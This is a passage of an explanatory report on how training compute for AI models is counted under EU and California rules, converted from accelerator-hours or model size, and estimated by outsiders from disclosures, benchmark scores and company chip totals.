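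California's rule is much shorter. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a transparency law for frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation, merged parameters or failed experiments. Because it lists only what the total "shall include", a developer could argue that generating synthetic data is separate from the training run, and a regulator could argue the opposite.

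SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition. The department must consider how simple the definition is to apply and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. Those criteria favour a short list of what counts, since an outsider is more likely to find evidence of a large training run than of a private dataset's origins.

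Erben and colleagues proposed that the EU count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and computation that creates inputs specific to the model's current state. The second category includes answers that a model writes during its own reinforcement learning. They would exclude synthetic datasets that any developer could reuse, because these are like text written by people and an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced them. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the AI Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Some in the industry also want the Commission to drop its synthetic data requirement, arguing that a generated dataset is unlikely to be used in full in the final training data.

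Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Leaving out the search would remove more than 99% of the total. By contrast, they estimate that one later stage of training for the language model Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the work of an auxiliary model. The original training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so including or excluding the later stage would barely change the total.

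| Work | European Commission | State of California | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Counts only if specific to the model in training |
| Training parameters that the developer later merges | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts, with any shared base included once |
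| Failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Training a distillation parent | Need not count | Not mentioned | Does not normally count, but running the parent does |

### The same model above and below the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a developer pre-trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and improved it with 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The model also learned by distillation from a larger parent model, which took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate synthetic data with the parent, then kept a tenth of the samples and published none of them.

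| What the rule includes | Total FLOP | Position relative to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| The above, plus the synthetic data that the developer kept | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| The above, plus the synthetic data that the developer discarded | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| The above, plus the parent's training | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |

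The Commission's rule gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, although the excess is well within the 30% error that the guidelines allow. The total exceeds the threshold only because it includes the discarded samples, which were never used to train the model. Counting them is defensible because the developer had to generate them to find the best tenth.

Publishing the synthetic data would, on a literal reading, bring the total back down to 9 × 10²⁴, even though the model would not change. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for a developer who collects the data from the internet, but much less for the developer who generated it and has the logs.

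All five totals are below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the choice of rule makes no difference there. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the choice would matter, because the stages that SB 53 names would add up to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, and including the synthetic data would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

It is also less clear than the table suggests whether the parent's training counts under the EU rules. A law firm's commentary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute towards distilled versions and quantised ones, which store the parameters as shorter numbers. On this reading, a smaller version remains a general-purpose model if the larger one was.

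This fits the Commission's broad definition of a model, which mentions distillation and quantisation, but it is hard to reconcile with the exemption for training a distillation parent. The law firm is probably right about a quantised copy, because the copy comes directly from the original's pre-training run. A distilled model with its own pre-training run, like the one in the example, looks more like a separate model that the exemption covers.

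The parent's training is the largest amount in the example, so exempting it leaves out most of the computation behind the model. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that existing compute measures miss much of what now makes models capable. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers have since come to rely more on distillation, synthetic data and reward models. For example, Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of its pre-training budget, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

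Even with the missing items added, the total might not be a good measure of capability. Epoch AI also points out that some FLOP improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, which Epoch AI believes o1 was based on, scored 48%. The extra training for reasoning probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. When a capability comes from a parent or auxiliary model, Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of that model's compute the capability represents. If the full 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP counted, a model that learned a lot from its parent would have the same total as one that learned very little.

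Epoch AI still thinks compute is useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny, even if it can't precisely predict what they can do. Its database adds the compute from pre-training and later training, and leaves out synthetic data. For the hypothetical model, this gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a regulator who relied on the database would place the model below the EU threshold.

### Compute that several models share

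A rule for assigning work to one model doesn't cover work that several models share. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and makes three products from it, using another 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on each, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each product's total includes the whole base, each has 9 × 10²⁴, and the three totals add up to 2.7 × 10²⁵. If the developer divides the base equally among them, each has about 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the three add up to the 1.1 × 10²⁵ actually used.

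Counting all of the base model's compute toward each variant suits a legal threshold, which concerns how much computation produced the model. If that compute were divided among the variants, a developer could lower every model's figure by releasing more of them. Dividing it makes sense in a report of costs or emissions, where the models' figures should add up to the total.

The European Commission may treat all three products as a single model, since one developer made them all from one pre-training run. A literal reading of this gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold, even though no single product took more than 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make. The guidelines' annex on training compute does not address variants that a developer produces side by side.

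If the developer merged the three products into one model, Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the separate training of each, again giving 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, they instead suggest counting only the constituent that took the most compute. A model built from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would then count as 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's wording seems to require adding them together, which would give 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had found no evidence of this.

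Datasets can be shared too. If the developer in the earlier example trained five models on its private synthetic data, each model's EU total would apparently include the full 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding the totals would count that compute five times. A developer may need both the full figure for each model and a company total without double counting. It can produce them if its log links the job that generated the data to every model that used it. If the log allows only one model name per job, four of the five models will appear to have taken less compute than they did.

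## Converting accelerator-hours into training operations

Once a developer knows which accelerator-hours went into training a model, it can convert them into FLOP using the speed of the chips. It can also calculate the FLOP from the model's size and the amount of training data. The European Commission accepts either method under the AI Act, and a developer with the records for both can use one method to check the other.

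### The two formulas

The hardware formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak throughput in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation. N times L is the accelerator-hours expressed in seconds. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

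One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each H100 has a peak of 989 TFLOP per second (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second), and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying the GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak rate and 0.5 gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The architecture formula is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the Commission calculates 6PD = 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This method needs no information about the chips, so a developer can use it before training starts.

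### Where the six comes from, and when it fails

Training on a token starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction. This takes about two FLOP per parameter, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then runs a backward pass to calculate how to change the parameters. This takes about four FLOP per parameter, because at each layer the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Together, the two passes take about six FLOP per parameter.

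Other training procedures use a different number of FLOP per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues count four for frozen parameters, because the software doesn't compute updates for them. They count eight for a kind of preference training in which a fixed copy of the model also processes every token, which adds a forward pass. Reinforcement learning also requires FLOP to generate the answers the model learns from. *ThunderSync* (2026), which describes a way to speed up reinforcement learning, warns that neither the total nor the active parameter count is enough by itself to calculate the FLOP.

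For mixture-of-experts models, P has to be the number of active parameters. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla et al., 2026) describes an Italian model that has 16 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. For its 2.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, the formula gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP with active parameters. Using total parameters gives 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than five times too high.

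Repeated data causes errors in the other direction. D is the number of tokens the model processed, so a token processed ten times counts ten times. In another of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs (passes through the dataset), which comes to about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the size of the dataset for D would give less than a hundredth of that FLOP figure.

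The formula also leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, known as its context, and not just with the number of parameters. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds a term for it:

FLOP per token = 6 · (parameters, excluding input embeddings) + 12 · layers · width · context length

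The input embeddings are a lookup table for tokens, so they need almost no arithmetic. For a model with 32 layers, a width (the number of values representing each token) of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, the attention term is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 22% of the total. Attention's share is usually smaller in larger models, because the number of parameters grows faster than the width. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. The difference is about 6%, even though around 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

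The Commission recommends the simple formula only for some "large" models. A footnote defines a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Taken literally, this excludes no language model, because a context of 120,000 tokens requires significantly more than 10,000 parameters and language models have billions. The Commission probably meant the model's width instead of its parameter count. But the model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* has six times the minimum width, and attention is still more than a fifth of its arithmetic.

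The formula 6 · P · D can be badly wrong for small models with long contexts. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports training a model with 259 million parameters on 10 billion tokens at several context lengths. Training took 27.9 GPU-hours with a context of 512 tokens and 83.4 with 32,000, but the formula gives the same result for both.

### Why utilisation dominates the error

The number of chips and the hours come from logs, and the peak comes from a datasheet. Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four to establish, and plausible values for it vary the most. Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 10 million H100-hours:

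| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 28% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 1.42 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

All three values are ordinary for language models, but the first puts the model well below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and the last well above it. The developer would have to lose half of its job logs to make an equally large error in the number of hours.

Engineers usually measure "model FLOPs utilisation", or MFU, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines as:

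MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP required per token) ÷ peak throughput

MFU calculations normally assume the same six FLOP per parameter per token as the architecture formula. If a developer puts an MFU calculated this way into the hardware formula, the peak cancels out, leaving the number of tokens times the FLOP per token, which is 6 · P · D again. The two formulas then agree automatically unless someone has miscounted the hours or the tokens, so their agreement doesn't show that six was the right number to use.

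An analyst can also run the calculation backwards to find the utilisation that would make the two formulas agree. *BYOD* (2026) did this for LLaDA, a language model whose developers reported 130,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed MFU of 40%, 6 · P · D predicted 77,519 GPU-hours, so the implied utilisation was 23.9%. The assumed 40% was in line with earlier measurements on H100s, which had found 39% to 45%. *BYOD* cautions that implied utilisation is not a measurement. It absorbs every other error in the calculation, including any arithmetic that 6 · P · D leaves out.

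The easiest mistake to make is to replace MFU with the figure that monitoring software calls "GPU utilisation", which measures how much of the time the chip is busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* explains that this figure can stay high while MFU falls if the chip is mostly moving data. The Commission describes U as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" and doesn't mention MFU, so a developer could copy the number from a dashboard and believe it had followed the guidelines.

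Hardware counters of arithmetic come much closer, although, unlike MFU, they include calculations that the software repeats to save memory.

### Using the wrong peak

Chipmakers often advertise a peak that ordinary training can't reach. Nvidia gives 360,000 TFLOP per second for a rack of 72 GPUs in its GB200 system, or 5,000 for each GPU. This figure assumes sparsity, which means setting half of the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses the dense peak, which assumes no skipping and is half as high. If a developer multiplied a normal MFU by the advertised figure, its estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

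The peak must also be the one used to calculate the utilisation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* trains models partly with 4-bit numbers, but reports their utilisation as a share of the 16-bit peak so that readers can compare speeds. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles a chip's peak, so multiplying that percentage by the 4-bit peak would overstate the compute by about a factor of four. The result needs no adjustment for precision, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

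If jobs using different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format. This may overestimate the compute, which they consider the safer error for a regulator.

### Restarts, waiting and failed runs

Utilisation and hours have to cover the same period. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for pre-training once it was running steadily, but only 18% when the average includes the slow steps after each restart. Applying 21% to all the steps, including the slow ones, would overstate the compute by about a sixth. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a larger gap. For part of the training, the number of tokens divided by the total elapsed time was about 30% below the sustained rate. Multiplying the sustained rate by the elapsed time would therefore overstate the compute by more than 40%.

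Interruptions don't always lower utilisation this much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the frequent GPU failures in Llama 3's training lowered it by only 1%.

In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers while others train on them. *ThunderSync* reports "trainer active MFU", which despite its name includes the time the training chips spend waiting for answers, but excludes the chips that generate them. The figure therefore applies to the training chips' total hours, not to their busy hours or the whole cluster's hours.

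The total can also mistakenly include whole runs. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), which describes an image generator, reports that the project used about 1.1 million GPU-hours, including failed early runs and experiments left out of the main paper. The experiments in the main paper took 0.72 million. *It's All Training* (2026) collected every job related to a synthetic dataset from the scheduler's log and found that only 6,145 of 16,044 GPU-hours went into producing the final version. It then assumed an MFU of 20%, because the team had not tracked utilisation for every job. An analyst who applied the same 20% to all the jobs would get 2.6 times as many FLOP.

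Even a careful log can count hours in different ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours for each stage of a released model and leaves out discarded runs and retries. For one stage, however, it gives the full time the team reserved the cluster, including startup and recovery. That stage accounts for about 9% of the listed hours, and converting them into operations requires a lower utilisation figure than for a stage that lists only productive time.

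### Two published accounts: Thomson and EngGPT2

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check their calculations, but two reports from 2026 do. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes Thomson-1.0-Large, which the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training an existing open model, Qwen3.5-397B. Ciarfaglia and colleagues (2026) trained EngGPT2 from scratch. Both teams calculated the training operations for each stage by multiplying GPU-hours by peak throughput and utilisation.

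| Model and stage | GPU-hours | Stated utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson: continued pre-training | 36,300 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Thomson: preference training | 1,000 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Thomson: reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 15,400 | 35% | 4.3 × 10²² |
| Thomson: reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 35,100 | 56% | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| EngGPT2: pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
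| EngGPT2: long-context training | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| EngGPT2: mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| EngGPT2: post-training | 4,000 | Below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

Thomson's stages add up to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chen and colleagues note that this is about 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30% utilisation throughout. They present the higher figure as more realistic because it is based on measurements, although they measured a smaller model and applied the results to the large one.

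They don't define utilisation, however, and 85% is far above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider usual. They give 6 · P · D as an independent check but report no result from it. According to their report, the continued pre-training had a budget of 200 billion tokens, and the model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. With these inputs, the formula gives 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, about a twelfth of the 2.5 × 10²³ in their account, which implies a utilisation of about 7%. Attention adds to the true figure, but with sequences of 8,192 tokens it would add far less than a factor of twelve.

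Using the total number of parameters doesn't support the 85% figure either, because it gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the chips could have performed in that time at full speed.

The 85% is most likely the share of time the GPUs were busy. Chen and colleagues' margin of only 1.2 percentage points doesn't rule this out, because busy time can also be very steady. Correcting this one stage would cut the model's total to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the result of the flat 30% assumption that the measurements were meant to improve on. The other stages may need correcting too. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their own training was far below 10²⁵ FLOP still holds, because even at 100% utilisation it would have come to 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That total excludes the original training of Qwen3.5.

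EngGPT2's figures are much more consistent. Ciarfaglia and colleagues use MFU, and the speeds they report agree with it. In the first stage of pre-training, for example, each GPU performed 70.74 TFLOP per second, about 22.6% of the Nvidia A100's peak of 312 TFLOP per second. For pre-training as a whole, the hardware formula gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is 22% more than the 4.5 × 10²² given by 6 · P · D. Part of the gap is probably rounding, because the report also gives the active share of the parameters as 20.27%, or about 3.2 billion, which would raise the second figure to 4.9 × 10²². Attention could account for much of the rest.

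Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the low 8% utilisation in mid-training to the way the software processed and masked the data. This figure barely affects the total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, since pre-training took 93% of the GPU-hours. Applying 21% to every stage would have raised the total by about 5%. Separate figures for each stage matter more for Thomson, where the second stage of reinforcement learning took 40% of the hours and its stated utilisation has a margin of 19 percentage points.

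Overall utilisation matters a lot for EngGPT2, though. Its total is below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose, although the developers classify it as general-purpose anyway. If they had assumed 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its example, the same GPU-hours would have given 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Researchers disagree about which formula to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations from the architecture when it can, because hardware estimates typically require a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulation because it is simple, it works for any training method, and cloud providers could help to verify it. Developers may regard the architecture and dataset size needed for the other formula as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of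 two at most.

Thomson's continued pre-training is well outside that range, and the token count and active parameters revealed the problem. A regulator with only the hardware figures would have seen a complete calculation that followed the Commission's formula, and the only warning would have been that 85% looked too high.

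## Estimating training compute without the developer's records

Both conversion formulas need inputs that usually only the developer has: accelerator-hours and utilisation for one, and the model's size and the amount of training data for the other. Many developers publish neither pair. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 86 that might qualify but had no confirmed training details.

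Without the developer's records, outsiders have to estimate training compute from press reports, prices or the model's behaviour. Epoch AI does this for a database of more than 3,700 models and publishes its methods.

### Reported figures, hardware and model size

The most reliable entries copy a figure that the developer announced, such as Inflection AI's 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its model Inflection-2.

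If the developer described only its hardware, Epoch AI applies the hardware formula and makes assumptions about whatever is missing. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of Nvidia V100 chip time, but didn't give the formula's other two inputs. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, as was usual for a large company at the time, and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

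Utilisation is nearly always a guess. When Epoch AI studied trends in training hardware, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models. An unknown number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT, a model for medical records, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's faster circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that this could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

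The architecture formula avoids both problems if the developer has published the model's size and the number of training tokens. For closed models, researchers have tried to estimate the size from the model's factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, some of them very obscure. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them in its parameters. Li fitted a line to the results from 93 open models and found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used the line to estimate the size of closed models from their scores.

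On models of known size, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The largest error was for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, estimated at about 490 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Refusals also distort the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often, not to its being smaller. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead tests how well models have memorised popular texts, and presents the results as lower bounds on size.

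Neither method gives training compute. The knowledge stored in a model depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones, but the formula uses active parameters. The number of training tokens is also unknown.

### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be, and defines each grade as a 90% interval. The last column shows each grade's interval for a hypothetical estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

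| Grade | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The estimate is twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but all three ranges include values below the threshold. A Confident estimate has to exceed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its whole range to be above the threshold, and a Speculative one has to exceed 3.1 × 10²⁶.

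Epoch AI can grade an estimate Confident even if utilisation is a guess between 30% and 50%. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a Speculative grade, because the estimate of its compute relies on secondhand reports about OpenAI's hardware and the length of the training run. A model's grade reflects whichever of its compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain, so the compute figure can be more certain than the grade suggests. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure "low-precision", the middle of that list's three labels.

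### Inferring compute from test scores

When even secondhand reports are missing, the analyst can fall back on how well the model performs. Models trained with more compute generally score higher on benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability. The method fits this relationship on models whose compute is known and uses it to predict the compute of a model whose score is known. A simple version is:

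logit(S) = a + b · log₁₀(C)

S is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, and logit(S) is the natural logarithm of S ÷ (1 − S), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The analyst estimates a and b from the models with known compute and then solves for C:

log₁₀(C) = (logit(S) − a) ÷ b

Epoch AI fits a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark and takes the median of the resulting estimates. Using several benchmarks helps because individual tasks are less predictable than aggregate scores, as Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found.

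Small differences in score imply large differences in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted an extended version of the equation to 809 models and found b to be 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With that slope, a rise in score from 50% to 55% implies 1.8 times as much compute, and a rise from 90% to 95% implies nearly nine times as much. The method therefore works worst on the strongest models, unless the benchmark is hard enough that they still get many questions wrong.

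Epoch AI tested its version by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
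| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were too high. Two of those, for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were above 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was below it. No estimate wrongly put a model below that threshold. Seven tests are too few to establish a bias, but a regulator using the method should probably expect more false alarms than misses.

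### Counting models above 10²⁵ FLOP

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. To find them, it searched the recent releases of companies with enough hardware, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to exceed the threshold became a candidate. Epoch AI didn't count variants built on the same large model separately.

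Only nine of the 33 estimates are labeled "high-precision". Fourteen are low-precision, including several based on test scores, and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, is on the list because people preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing power.

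Judgement can also determine whether a model meets the list's compute threshold. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the amount Inflection-2 had used, because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. But a better model doesn't necessarily take more compute, and without this assumption Inflection-2.5 would not be on the list.

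Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. If all of them were above it, the count would be 55. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts even wider ranges, with 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

### Why the relationship between scores and compute drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that developers in the year from late 2022 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the performance of models released between mid-2024 and early 2025. An analyst using a curve fitted to the older models would therefore overestimate the newer models' compute by about that factor.

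Epoch AI tried to limit this by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. This lowers the estimates, but how much depends on which models the analyst considers comparable. Epoch AI also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from scores, because the model came out later than the others and probably used less compute than a score-based estimate would give.

Efficiency also differs between developers at any one time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's results, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. By those estimates, a DeepSeek model would have taken about 26 times as much compute as a Microsoft model with the same score. One reason for such differences may be distillation, which can pass on a stronger model's abilities without repeating that model's training. ChinaTalk's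 *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that companies close behind the leaders can copy methods that others have already paid to develop.

After accounting for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues still found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, an estimate of training compute from a single test score would have an 80% interval of about a factor of six in either direction, even when the developer and release date are known.

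Heavier post-training (the stages after pre-training) causes a related error. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before these later stages, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's comparison of this loss with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

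| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored lower than o1 and o3. An analyst with only the scores would conclude that o3 took more compute than GPT-4.5. That could be true if o3's reinforcement learning was very large, but the analyst couldn't tell from the scores. Epoch AI doesn't use the method on reasoning models such as o1, which excludes many of the leading models released since.

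### Disclosed models are a poor sample

All the models in Epoch AI's accuracy test came from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish enough about their training for outsiders to know how much compute it used. The method is most needed for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which don't publish enough. If these three companies train models more efficiently than the tested developers, the estimates for their models will be too high, and a test on open models can't detect that error.

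Adding closed models to the regression doesn't help much, because someone has to guess their compute first. Mertens and colleagues took such guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They estimated that OpenAI's compute was about ten times as effective as small developers'. But the standard error on the underlying coefficient is nearly as large as the coefficient, so the data are also consistent with no advantage.

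Guesses for the same model can be very far apart. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), which is about 60 times Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵. Even the interval for a Speculative grade wouldn't cover this gap. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, scale was still the main driver of performance at the frontier, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the individual numbers.

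Using compute figures inferred from scores to study how scores relate to compute is circular, because the analyst used that relationship to produce the figures. Epoch AI therefore marks these entries in its database and warns users to exclude them from such studies.

### Company totals as an upper bound

A company's total compute also caps what any one of its models can have used. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix and the power each chip draws to convert this into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, was 1.64 million.

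At full speed with 8-bit numbers, 1.74 million H100s would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days. That is about 2,700 times the EU threshold, so it is almost useless as an upper limit on any one model's training compute. The same chips also ran experiments and served customers.

The evidence for Anthropic conflicts. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic's capacity was about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. It describes an earlier set of these company estimates, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), as more tentative than its standard data.

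Estimating a model's training compute from its developer's total chips requires guessing what share of them the model used and for how long. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, did this for Anthropic's Mythos. The commenter assumed 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, and got 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips' speed is known, but no public information confirms the 300 megawatts or the three months, and the estimate is proportional to each.

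### Estimates compared with later disclosures

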